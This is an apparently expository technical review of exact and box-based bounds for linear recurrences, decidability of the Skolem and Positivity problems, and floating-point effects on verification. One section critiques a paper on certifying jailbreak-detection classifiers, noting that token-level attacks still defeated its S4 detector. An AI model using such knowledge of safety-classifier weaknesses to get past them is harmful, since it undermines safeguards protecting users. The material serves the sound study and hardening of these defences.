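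The effect is stronger in larger networks. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) consider layers that each apply a random rotation or reflection in n dimensions, which never lengthens a vector. If each input can vary by ±1, the exact half-width of each output is about √(2n/π), however many layers there are. Box propagation multiplies the half-width by that factor at every layer. With n = 64 and ten layers, the exact half-width is therefore about 6.4, while box propagation gives about 110 million.

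### Ways to avoid the loss

The simplest remedy is to compute the exact formula, which takes little work if it starts from the output. The computation multiplies the row C repeatedly by A, producing C, CA, CA^2 and so on. At each step, it multiplies the current row by B and adds the 1-norm of the result to a running total, taking D into account in the first term. For n units, each step takes about n^2 multiplications, and no box is needed.

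This is an instance of a general method that uses support functions. The support function of a set gives the largest value that a chosen weighted sum takes in the set. Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, show that for a linear recurrence one can find this largest value by applying the transposed transition matrix to the weights and adding up the contributions of the inputs. The inputs may vary within any closed, bounded, convex set. On a Pentium IV in 2008, they computed exact bounds on one output of a 500-unit system for 100 steps in 0.28 seconds. The fastest earlier algorithm they knew of took 86 seconds.

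Zonotopes are the usual choice for computing the whole set of possible states rather than just one score. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope by a centre and a list of generators. Each point in it is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Multiplying the centre and the generators by A gives exactly the set of transformed states, so the set need not be enclosed in a box. In the rotating recurrence, every step adds one generator for the new input. An input that moves both p and q remains a single generator with two coordinates, so its effects can cancel in later steps.

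Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the same method, which they call affine arithmetic, with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the two expressions separately and adding the results gives a range of −5 to 9. Adding the expressions first leaves 2 + z, which has a range of 1 to 3. However, the list of generators gets longer with every step. For time-invariant systems, the algorithms in *Efficient computation of reachable sets of linear time-invariant systems with inputs* reduce this burden and still avoid the wrapping effect. Althoff and Frehse, in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, describe zonotopes and support functions as the most scalable representations for linear systems and propose using them together.

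Another method keeps the boxes but draws them less often. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) tests this along with several changes of coordinates. In the rotating recurrence, two steps turn the state by 90 degrees, which swaps the coordinates, flips the sign of one and shrinks both. A box drawn only after every second step fits exactly, and its half-width for p approaches the true value, 6.26d.

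### What keeps the interval bounded

The exact half-width never decreases as the sequence gets longer, because each new step adds another absolute value. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the half-width approaches a finite limit, because the entries of A^k eventually shrink at least as fast as r^k for some r below 1. This limit bounds the half-width for sequences of every length, although many other questions have no such simple answer when the length is unbounded.

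Volkova and colleagues also state the converse, that the output stays bounded only if the spectral radius is below 1. This needs a small qualification, because a unit that grows without limit does not affect the score if C gives it zero weight and it feeds no other unit.

The half-width from box propagation follows the powers of |A| instead of A, so its long-run growth depends on the spectral radius of |A|. Some analyses use the row-sum norm of A, which is easier to compute. The spectral radius of A is at most that of |A|, which is at most the row-sum norm, and the three can lie on different sides of 1.

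| Transition matrix | Spectral radius | Spectral radius of absolute values | Row-sum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The two-unit recurrence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 45-degree turn, shrunk by 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Revol's filter | 0.95 | 2.21 | 2.7 |

The square of the first matrix is zero, so an input has no influence on the state after two steps. Both intervals stop growing at once, even though the matrix has a row-sum norm of 2. In the two-unit recurrence, whose row-sum norm is 1, the exact half-width approaches 4d and the box half-width approaches 6d.

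Revol's filter is an ordinary signal-processing filter in which each output is 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus 0.047 times the sum of the three latest inputs. With inputs between 9.95 and 10.05, the output settles near 14. The exact formula gives a long-run output range about 0.55 wide. When Revol ran the same filter with boxes, the width was 117 after 10 steps and about 10^33 after 100.

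If A is diagonal, as in S4 and Mamba, all three numbers are equal. The box then converges whenever the spectral radius is below 1, but it can still be wider than the exact bounds. For example, if a score adds two units with factors of 0.9 and −0.9 that receive the same input, every second term of the score's impulse response cancels. The exact half-width then approaches 10.5d, compared with 20d for the box.

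### Thapliyal's classifier of toxic comments

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies box propagation to safety heads, small classifiers that check a language model's input for harmful requests before the model responds. The paper proposes keeping ‖A‖, the row-sum norm of the transition matrix, below 1, which it calls the contraction condition. It proves that under this condition the half-width of the state box never exceeds d‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖), where ‖B‖ is also a row-sum norm. It also claims that a classifier can be certified if and only if it meets this condition.

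Thapliyal tested this on a small linear recurrence with eight state units. The model reads comments of up to 64 words, represents each word by an embedding of 32 numbers, and labels a comment toxic if its final score is above zero. Thapliyal trained it on 10,000 comments from a public collection and measured certification on another 600. To enforce the condition, Thapliyal added a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the amount by which the row-sum norm exceeds 1 and is zero otherwise, so training needs no special procedure. The final norm was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it.

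The paper counts a comment as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and the whole box interval lies on the correct side of zero. The percentages below are shares of the correctly classified comments.

| Largest change per embedding coordinate | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
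| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

For this classifier, the penalty made box certification much more successful, and accuracy hardly changed with the penalty's strength.

The certified changes are very small, however. Thapliyal measured how far an embedding moves when a word loses a letter or is replaced by a synonym, and acknowledges that 0.0001 is well below the average distance for a typing error. A change of 0.001 only reaches the lower end of the range for synonyms. The comparison is rough, because the certificate covers slight changes to the embeddings of every word in the comment, while a typing error causes a large change in just one.

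The results for toxic comments, which matter most in a safety classifier, are also based on few comments. With the penalty, the certified shares are 58.8, 44.1, 23.5, 11.8 and 5.9 per cent, which equal 20, 15, 8, 4 and 2 comments out of 34. The test set therefore probably had only about 34 toxic comments that this model classified correctly.

The variation between training runs is harder to interpret. The paper gives the overall figure at 0.0001 as 59.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs. The 0.24 seems to be a fraction, or 24 percentage points, because the paper calls the variation moderate and attributes it partly to the small number of toxic comments. That would exceed the 18-point difference between the two models. If 0.24 is instead in percentage points, the result is very stable. The paper also gives the share that the penalised model certifies as 68 per cent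 in one passage. Another passage says that the other model certifies nothing from 32 steps onwards, but a later one gives 42.1 per cent at 64 steps, and only the later figure fits the table.

### Is contraction the right condition?

Box propagation gives exact bounds for one step of a linear recurrence when the state's coordinates vary independently. After the first step, the coordinates usually depend on the same earlier inputs, so the bounds can be too wide, as they are for the rotating state from the third step onwards. Thapliyal, however, calls the method exact for linear recurrences and its interval the tightest possible, arguing that splitting A into its positive and negative entries gives exact bounds for a linear map.

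The table of certified comments therefore shows only what box propagation can prove about the two models. Some comments that box propagation failed to certify for the unpenalised model may still be robust. The exact formula would settle this with 63 multiplications of a row of eight numbers by an 8 by 8 matrix, and one such calculation would cover every comment of 64 words. Thapliyal started training from a matrix close to 0.9 times the identity, so the exact and box intervals may not differ much here. But without the exact figures, nobody can tell how much the penalty made the classifier more robust and how much it only tightened the boxes.

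The contraction condition is sufficient for a bounded interval but not necessary. Thapliyal's proposition is that if the row-sum norm is 1 or more, the box grows without limit, at least as fast as the powers of the norm. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) is a counterexample, and so is the two-unit recurrence. The proof sketch shows only that an upper bound on the box diverges, which does not imply that the box itself does. A spectral radius below 1 is enough to keep the exact interval bounded.

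The theory also predicts no sudden change at a norm of 1 for sequences of fixed length, although Thapliyal reports a sharp transition there and takes it as confirmation. Leaving out the factor d‖B‖, the paper's upper bound after 64 steps rises smoothly from 62 for a norm of 0.999 to 64 for a norm of 1 and 66 for a norm of 1.001. The unpenalised model, with a norm of 1.091, has a far worse bound of about 2,900, but this comes from 64 steps of growth at 9 per cent each.

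Thapliyal suggests that larger scores would do more for certification than further work on A. On toxic comments that the classifier got right, the average score was 0.14, while the half-width at a change of 0.001 was mostly between 0.11 and 0.18. Larger scores help only if the half-width grows more slowly than they do. Multiplying C and D by ten, for example, would multiply both the score and the half-width by ten and certify the same comments. Certification at a given change depends on the ratio of the score to the sum of the 1-norms, and training could aim at that ratio directly.

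### The jailbreak detector and the linear probe

The second half of the paper concerns jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a language model produce harmful material. Thapliyal trained a detector with two S4 layers on the token embeddings of a small Mamba model (130 million parameters). Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads. The detector averages its second S4 layer's outputs over the prompt and computes a score from the average.

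The proposition applies only to the eight-unit classifier and, as the paper acknowledges, does not cover this detector. Before averaging, the detector uses layer normalisation, which is nonlinear because it divides each list of numbers by a measure of that list's spread. Penalising the norms of the two transition matrices limits how much each recurrence can amplify a change, but a guarantee for the whole detector would also need a limit on amplification across its nonlinear layers.

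Thapliyal compared the detector with a logistic regression (a linear classifier) whose only input is the average of the token embeddings. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Benchmark | S4 detector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| AdvBench | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench | 0.947 | 1.000 |

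The logistic regression also caught all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 398 of the 400 in HarmBench, while the S4 detector caught 517 and 395. Thapliyal concedes that the recurrence adds nothing to detection, but argues for the S4 detector because it can be certified, whereas a classifier that uses averaged embeddings cannot.

A logistic regression converts a linear score w·x + b into a probability, and its predicted class depends only on which side of a threshold the score is on. If each coordinate of x changes by at most d, the score changes by at most d‖w‖_1. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves this for linear classifiers and derives the certified radius, which is the distance from the score to the threshold divided by ‖w‖_1.

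Averaging the token embeddings leaves the formula valid for prompts of any length. If each coordinate of each embedding moves by at most d, each coordinate of the average also moves by at most d, and by exactly d if all tokens shift by d in the same direction. For example, if the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, their 1-norm is 1. If the score is 0.4 above the threshold, the label is then safe from any change smaller than 0.4 per coordinate. If an attacker can alter only 5 tokens in a prompt of 50, the average moves by at most a tenth as much, and the safe limit per coordinate rises to 4.

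The probe fits the paper's framework because, for prompts of T tokens, it is a linear recurrence with one unit that adds w·u_t/T to its previous value at each step. Its transition matrix is the number 1, so it violates the contraction condition, but its exact half-width is d‖w‖_1 for every T. Box propagation gives the same half-width if it treats this unit as the whole state.

The logistic regression is the better of the two jailbreak detectors and the only one with an exact certificate. The certificate's value depends on the size of the radius, which a perfect AUROC does not reveal because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, not their distance from the threshold. Attacks can also change whole tokens instead of moving embeddings slightly, and such attacks still defeated the S4 detector.

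## Where exact analysis stops: unlimited time and rounding

The exact bounds on a linear recurrence assume that either the number of steps is fixed or the influence of old inputs dies away. They also assume that the computer adds and multiplies without error. If a recurrence can run forever, some simply stated questions about its score become number theory problems that have been unsolved for decades. Because real computers round their results, a network that is linear in exact arithmetic can compute nonlinear functions.

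### Does the score ever reach zero?

A recurrence that runs without input from a starting state h_0 has the score u_t = C A^t h_0 after t steps. The Skolem Problem is to determine whether this score is ever exactly zero, and the Positivity Problem is to determine whether it is always at least zero. Each problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every choice of rational weights and starting values.

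A small example is u_(t+2) = 2u_(t+1) − 3u_t, starting from 1 and 1. The state holds the two latest scores, and the transition matrix has the rows (2, −3) and (1, 0). The first ten scores are 1, 1, −1, −5, −7, 1, 23, 43, 17 and −95. The third score is negative, which settles Positivity. Skolem is harder because the score keeps changing sign at irregular intervals, and no finite list of non-zero scores rules out a later zero. In this example, parity rules it out. If u_t is odd, then 3u_t is odd and 2u_(t+1) is even, so u_(t+2) is odd too. Since the first two scores are odd, every score is odd, and none can be zero.

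*Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, 2026) gives a four-unit example with scores (1 + 2^t)(1 + (−4)^t), which begin 4, −9, 85, −567 from t = 0. Neither factor can be zero, but an algorithm given only the recurrence does not have this factorization. Divisibility again gives a proof. Scores are divisible by 5 only at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, which are all even, and by 7 only at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on, which are all odd. No score is divisible by 35, so none is zero. Bacik shows that no power of a single odd prime could replace 35 in this proof.

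Skolem conjectured that if a recurrence with no repeated eigenvalues never reaches zero, even when run backwards in time, then some integer divides none of its terms. An algorithm could then search for a zero and such an integer in parallel until it found one. A second conjecture extends the method to forward time alone. As Bacik points out, the conjectures are needed only to guarantee that the search ends, and any answer it gives is correct without them.

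### The sizes that mathematicians can handle

By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, each score of a network with n units is, after the first few steps, a fixed weighted sum of at most n scores before it. The number of scores in this sum is the order of the recurrence. Ouaknine and Worrell (2013), in *Positivity Problems for Low-Order Linear Recurrence Sequences*, proved that Positivity is decidable up to order 5. *On the Positivity Problem for Simple Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2013) proves the same up to order 9 for recurrences without repeated eigenvalues.

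| Problem | Decidable up to | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Skolem | Order 4 | Open from order 5 |
| Positivity | Order 5 | Order 6 would require major advances in number theory |
| Positivity, no repeated eigenvalues | Order 9 | Order 14 would settle Skolem at order 5 |

These limits still stand. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, name order 5 as the first unsolved case for Skolem, but note that recurrences of higher order are decidable if at most three eigenvalues share the largest absolute value. *Positivity of arbitrary-order P-recursive sequences with a unique dominant root* (2026) gives the same limits for Positivity as the table.

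A bias or a nonzero threshold takes one unit, because one coordinate has to hold the constant 1. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) makes the same adjustment for program loops, so the result for order 5 covers loops with at most four variables.

If all scores are integers, an algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem, because an integer is non-zero exactly when its square minus 1 is at least 0. However, squaring the scores can raise the order of the recurrence from k to k(k + 1)/2, which is 15 for k = 5, and subtracting 1 can add one more.

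### Why these problems are hard

By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the zeros of a linear recurrence form a finite set together with finitely many regularly spaced sequences of steps. The known proofs give no bound on how late the last member of the finite set can come, so an algorithm that checks one step after another has no known point at which it can stop.

Luca and colleagues conjecture that, apart from some small cases and recurrences with regularly spaced zeros, every zero comes before step exp(exp(10 H log H)), so a search for zeros could stop there. Here H is the largest of the order, the absolute values of the coefficients and the absolute values of the starting scores. Their argument relies on a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers. They also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that the steps at which later zeros could occur are very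 sparse. Even if the bound holds, it is too large to use in practice, since for H = 12 it has about 10^129 digits.

Positivity is difficult for a different reason, which a six-unit recurrence can illustrate. Let θ be the angle of about 53.13 degrees whose cosine is 0.6 and whose sine is 0.8, and let the score be

u_t = t(1 − cos tθ) − r sin tθ

for some positive number r. The first term is never negative, but it comes close to zero whenever tθ is close to a whole number of turns. Just after a whole turn, the second term pulls the score down. Some trigonometry shows that the score is negative exactly when tθ has passed a whole number of turns by an angle x, less than half a turn, with tan(x/2) < r/t.

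With r = 0.499, the score is 0 at the start and 0.0008 after one step. It stays positive until step 61, when tθ is nine full turns plus 0.94 degrees and the score is about −0.00001. For a smaller r, the score first becomes negative later, if at all. Whether it does depends on how closely a fraction with denominator t can approximate θ/360°, compared with 1/t^2. Akshay, Bazille and colleagues (2022), in *On Robustness for the Skolem, Positivity and Ultimate Positivity Problems*, define the constants that measure this and note that they are unknown for most transcendental numbers. An algorithm for Positivity at order 6 would make these constants computable for many such numbers, so Ouaknine and Worrell do not expect one soon.

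### Reaching a target with chosen inputs

When the input at each step can be chosen from a permitted set, a second question is whether some sequence of inputs takes the state from a given start to a given target, with no limit on the number of steps. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, found that the answer depends heavily on the permitted set.

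| Permitted inputs | Deciding whether the target is reachable |
|---|---|
| An affine subspace, such as a whole line or plane | Possible in polynomial time |
| An affine subspace and the zero input | At least as hard as Skolem |
| A convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides | At least as hard as Positivity |
| A finite union of affine subspaces | Undecidable: no algorithm exists |

The first row gives an older result by Lipton and Kannan. It does not help with inputs of limited size, because a line or plane extends without limit.

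The proof for the second row reduces the Skolem Problem to reachability with inputs. Fijalkow and colleagues add one coordinate to the state, which starts at 0, doubles at every step and must equal 1 at the end. Every non-zero input adds 1 to this coordinate. If one is used before the last step, the coordinate doubles to at least 2 and can never return to 1. Reaching the target therefore requires a single non-zero input, at the last step. That input can cancel every original coordinate except the first, which must also be zero in the target. So the target is reachable exactly when the first coordinate becomes zero on its own at some step, which is the condition the Skolem Problem asks about.

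The proof for polytopes is similar and uses the last input to check whether a probability has reached one half. The polytope in that proof is not a box, so the proof does not show that the problem is equally hard when each input is constrained only by a lower and an upper limit.

Fijalkow and colleagues also give an algorithm for a restricted case, in which the state starts at zero, the inputs come from a polytope with zero in its interior, and the transition matrix has spectral radius below 1 and some power with only real eigenvalues. The 45-degree rotation from the discussion of box propagation meets the last condition, because four turns of 45 degrees reverse the state's direction. A rotation by the angle θ above does not, because no number of turns brings the state back to the line it started on.

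The algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One solves a linear program for each number of steps in turn, and succeeds if the target is reachable. The other looks for a flat surface that separates the target from all reachable states, and succeeds if the target is unreachable. Targets on the boundary of the reachable set are difficult. For example, a single unit that halves its state and adds an input between −1 and 1 can reach 1.999 in 11 steps, but it can only approach 2. To rule out a boundary point such as 2, the algorithm needs a surface that touches the edge of the reachable set. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the algorithm can always find such a surface with coefficients it can represent exactly.

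*On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Dantam and Pouly, 2021) studies the same question for states that change continuously according to x' = Ax + Bu, with each input between −1 and 1. Dantam and Pouly can decide whether a point is reachable if A is diagonalisable with rational eigenvalues, and in a few other special cases. Their algorithms for all two-dimensional systems and for all systems with real eigenvalues depend on Schanuel's conjecture, a widely believed but unproved statement about exponentials.

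A time limit helps less in continuous time than in discrete time. In discrete time, fixing the number of steps gives a linear program, but in continuous time Dantam and Pouly still need the conjecture for bounded time in general. If the target is a flat surface or a flat-sided set instead of a point, the problem is at least as hard as a continuous version of the Skolem or Positivity problem.

### What a margin changes

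Stability alone does not remove these difficulties. In the two-unit example, halving every entry of the transition matrix divides the score at step t by 2^t. The spectral radius falls from about 1.73 to 0.87, so the state decays to zero, but every score keeps its sign and any zeros occur at the same steps. Scaling down the transition matrix enough makes any recurrence stable without changing the answer to either problem.

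A nonzero threshold makes the question easier. Suppose the state starts at size 1, shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step, and triggers an alarm if its size is at least 0.01. Since 0.9^43 is about 0.0108 and 0.9^44 is about 0.0097, the alarm cannot go off at step 44 or later, so checking steps 0 to 43 settles the question for all time. A threshold ten times smaller adds about 22 steps. With a threshold of zero, the number of steps to check is infinite, and we are back to the Skolem problem.

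A similar argument works for any recurrence with a spectral radius below 1. The state may grow at first, but after t steps it is at most K r^t times its original size, for some K and some r below 1. The factor K adds some steps to the check. If bounded inputs keep arriving, the exact output interval approaches a limiting interval instead of shrinking to a point. Checking a threshold still takes only finitely many steps if the threshold is not an endpoint of that limiting interval.

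The unsolved cases may matter little in practice. *Characterising Robust Instances of Ultimate Positivity for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that the hard instances form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be among them. But allowing uncertainty does not always make a problem easier. Akshay and colleagues let the starting state lie anywhere in a ball around a given point. Deciding whether the score avoids zero from every point in a given ball would again require breakthroughs in number theory, but it is decidable whether some ball around the point has this property. They also cite a polynomial-time method for a version that allows a small error at every step.

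Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers errors at every step in a much wider class of systems, including nonlinear ones. Such a system is robust if every target that is reachable with arbitrarily small errors is also reachable with none. Reachability is undecidable in general but decidable for robust systems. If the permitted error is not too small relative to the size of the problem, deciding reachability is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can then solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, though it may take exponential time, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved with polynomial memory.

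Under Blanc's definition, a system is not robust if it has a target that it can reach with the help of any error, however small, but never exactly. This rules out even a unit that starts at 1 and halves its state at each step, because 0 is such a target.

Another approach restricts the claims instead of the systems. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) use a formal logic whose claims may contain strict inequalities but not exact equalities. For example, one can state that a score will exceed 0.5, but not that it will equal 0.5. They prove that every true reachability claim of this form has a proof in their system, with no limit on the running time. If the claim is false, the search for a proof may never end.

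*Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives computer-checkable proofs for systems of the form x' = Ax. A numerical program supplies an approximate solution, which nobody has to trust. If the approximation is accurate enough, there is a formal proof that the true solution stays within a stated distance of it, and a small, separately verified program can check that proof. In one example, the certified error over two units of time is about 0.004. The method covers strict inequalities, bounded and closed sets of starting states, and limited time. For a stable system with a margin, limited time is enough, because the earlier argument rules out everything after some point. Qian and Platzer add that even for linear equations, whether the state ever meets a given flat surface remains an open problem.

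### A linear network that is not linear

All of this assumes exact numbers, but most networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. A 32-bit float stores 23 fraction bits and usually implies a leading 1, so it has 24 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. The next float is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between these two floats, and the standard rule rounds it back down. A recurrent unit that counts ones therefore stops at 16,777,216, although in exact arithmetic its count would eventually pass any threshold.

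The rounding of very small numbers inspired an experiment by Jakob Foerster, who also worked on input-switched affine networks. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes it. The smallest positive ordinary 32-bit float is 2^(−126), or about 10^(−38). The format can represent still smaller numbers with fewer digits, but some software replaces them with zero, which programmers call underflow. TensorFlow, the software in the experiment, replaced them with zero in every operation except matrix multiplication.

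Underflow can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if m is the smallest positive normal float, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two terms first gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

The network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten output scores, with no activation function. The program divided the first hidden layer's values by 2^125 and multiplied the final scores by the same number. At this scale, underflow sets a hidden value to zero if its unscaled value is between −0.5 and 0.5, and leaves values outside that range almost unchanged. This nonlinear function acts on each unit much as an activation function would.

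Ordinary training could not use the underflow because backpropagation, the usual way of finding how the error depends on each weight, applies calculus as if the arithmetic were exact. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights, run the network with each, and move the weights towards the changes that worked best. This method needs only the network's actual results, which include any effects of rounding.

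| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values near underflow | above 99% | 96.7% |

The error rate on new digits fell from 8 to 3.3 per cent. OpenAI plausibly attributes the improvement to the underflow, but the two runs differed in both training method and the size of the values. A run with evolution strategies at an ordinary scale would have separated the two effects.

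### What rounding does to a proof

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true of the program that actually runs. A verifier that assumes a linear network's arithmetic is exact can be badly unsound, even when no numbers as small as 10^(−38) are involved.

No linear network can compute parity in exact arithmetic, but one that uses 32-bit floats can. A recurrent unit counts the ones in a string. The following layers subtract 0.25 from the count, add 16,777,216, and then subtract 16,777,216. The last layer subtracts the result from the original count. If the computer rounds after every layer, the values are as follows.

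| Ones | After subtracting 0.25 | After adding 16,777,216 | After subtracting it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 16,777,216 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 16,777,218 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 16,777,218 | 2 | 1 |

Floats just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding 16,777,216 to the count of ones rounds the count to an even number. For the first four million ones, the computed score is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. In exact arithmetic, the score is 0.25 for every string. With a threshold of 0.5, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would therefore prove that no change to the input can change the label, even though changing any single bit changes it in floating-point arithmetic.

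Multiplying the layers together, which is valid for any linear network in exact arithmetic, would also change what the program computes. The parity network would become a constant, and OpenAI's digit classifier would become a single linear layer, without the nonlinear effect it learned to use in training. A proof about the multiplied-out version applies to the original only if it also bounds the difference caused by rounding.

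For a linear recurrence, such a bound is easy to get because each rounding error acts like a small extra input added directly to the state, so the method for perturbed inputs also covers rounding. If rounding changes each coordinate of the state by at most e at every step, the final score changes by at most e times the sum of the 1-norms of C, CA, CA^2 and so on, with one term per step.

In the earlier two-unit recurrence with the score 2p − q, these norms are 3, 1.5 and 1.25 for three steps, or 5.75 in total. Multiplying by 0.5 or 2 is exact in binary, so each coordinate needs only one rounding per step. For values below 16, each rounding error is at most 2^(−21), or about 0.0000005. The total error, including one more rounding in the final score, is less than 0.000004. In exact arithmetic, the lowest score for inputs within 1 of 8, 4 and 2 was 3.75, so rounding cannot change the label "yes"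 for these inputs.

If this recurrence runs indefinitely, the sum of the norms approaches 8, so rounding errors stay bounded. For the counter, every norm is 1 and the sum grows with each step, so the method gives no guarantee for unlimited time. The method also would not wrongly certify OpenAI's classifier, which depends on its rounding errors. At the original scale, underflow can change each of 512 values in a hidden layer by up to 0.5, and a sound bound has to allow for all these changes together. The resulting interval would probably be far too wide to prove anything.

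Rounding also changes how hard it is to answer questions about unlimited time. *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* (2020) studies linear recurrences without input that round every coordinate to a multiple of some fixed number after each step. If the state stays within bounds, it can take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat one and then loop. Running the recurrence until the first repeat therefore shows whether it ever reaches a given target. But ten coordinates with 2^32 possible values each have 2^320 combinations, so the first repeat may take a very large number of steps. The paper proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. With exact arithmetic, the same question about a single target state has a polynomial-time algorithm, because running without input is a special case of Lipton and Kannan's result.

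## What fixed linear recurrences can represent once nonlinear layers are added

The state of a linear recurrence can hold two bits, but no weighted sum of the state's entries gives their parity. Models such as S4 pass the state through a nonlinear layer at each position, which is enough to approximate almost any function of sequences up to a known maximum length. This does not guarantee that one network can handle every length. For parity, that depends on the kind of nonlinear layer and on how precisely the computer stores numbers.

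### Reading an earlier bit out of the state

A single unit can start at zero and follow h_t = h_(t-1)/4 + x_t, where each input x_t is a bit. On the bits 1, 0, 1, its state is 1, then 1/4, then 17/16.

| Step | Bit | State | State minus current bit | Previous bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The last state is 1.01 in base 4, and its digits are the bits from newest to oldest. To recover the previous bit, the nonlinear layer subtracts the current bit, which it also receives, from the state, leaving a remainder r. If the previous bit was 1, r is at least 1/4. If it was 0, r comes only from older bits and is less than 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12. The expression 6 ReLU(r − 1/12) − 6 ReLU(r − 1/4) is 0 for r up to 1/12 and 1 for r from 1/4 upwards, so two ReLU units recover the previous bit exactly for strings of any length.

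With another ReLU unit, the network can then compute the parity of the previous bit b and the current bit x as b + x − 2 ReLU(b + x − 1). The contradiction at length two therefore no longer arises once a nonlinear layer follows the recurrence.

Older bits are harder to read. For the bit k steps back, the gap between the two cases is 2/3 divided by 4^k, which is about 0.17 for k = 1 but only 0.0000006 for k = 10. In exact arithmetic, this one number stores the whole string. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits, so it keeps only about the last 12 bits.

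### Universality for sequences of bounded length

With more units, a recurrence can also store arbitrary real numbers. Suppose two units add each new input, but one multiplies its old value by 1 and the other by 0.9. After the inputs u_1 and u_2, the states are p = u_1 + u_2 and q = 0.9u_1 + u_2, so u_1 = 10(p − q) and u_2 = p − u_1. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (Orvieto, De and colleagues, 2024) extends this to L inputs and L units. The matrix that turns the inputs into the states is a Vandermonde matrix, which contains the powers of each unit's factor. Its determinant is, up to sign, the product of the differences between the factors, so it is invertible whenever the factors are all different.

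Their universality theorem concerns a diagonal recurrence followed by a nonlinear layer with one hidden layer of its own. For any error ε, such a network can come within ε of a target function at every step and for every permitted input, under these conditions:

- The sequences have at most L steps, and the inputs stay within fixed bounds.
- The output at each step is a continuous function of the inputs so far and does not oscillate too quickly. A number called the Barron constant, which gives high frequencies more weight, has to be finite.
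- The recurrence has at least as many units as the set of input sequences has dimensions. For sequences without any special structure and with M numbers per step, that means LM units.
- The nonlinear layer is wide enough, which requires more units for longer sequences and smaller errors.

In the proof, the recurrence stores the inputs without loss, and the nonlinear layer computes the target from them, since a wide enough layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set. The same layer acts at every position, but the rule for decoding the state changes with the number of inputs received. Orvieto and colleagues therefore include an extra unit that adds 1 at every step, which gives the layer the current position in the sequence.

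They give the required width of the nonlinear layer as proportional to L/ε². Their derivation seems to imply at least L²/ε², because the bound they use contains the square of the Barron constant, and they show only that this constant grows no faster than L. The theorem holds either way, but long sequences may need a much wider layer than the stated width suggests.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, and Orvieto and colleagues leave finite precision to future work. Precision matters because decoding can magnify errors. In the example with factors 1 and 0.9, errors of 0.01 in p and q can shift the recovered u_1 by 0.2. With factors 1 and −1, u_1 is (p − q)/2, and the same errors shift it by at most 0.01. The condition number measures this magnification. For real factors, it grows exponentially with the number of units. For complex factors spaced evenly around the unit circle, it is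 exactly 1, the best possible value. These factors have absolute value 1, so they rotate the state without shrinking it, and the exact output interval of the recurrence can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

In practice, a recurrence can often use fewer units than the theorem requires, because real inputs have structure. Orvieto and colleagues fed handwritten digits to a recurrence one pixel at a time and trained it together with a decoder to rebuild each image from the final state. Each image has 784 pixels, but 256 units were enough for nearly perfect reconstruction. Training worked best when the factors started with absolute values between 0.9 and 0.999. In another test, 128 recurrent units and a nonlinear layer with 256 hidden units learned to imitate a simulated chain of protein reactions over 2,048 steps, with almost the same error on new inputs as on the training data.

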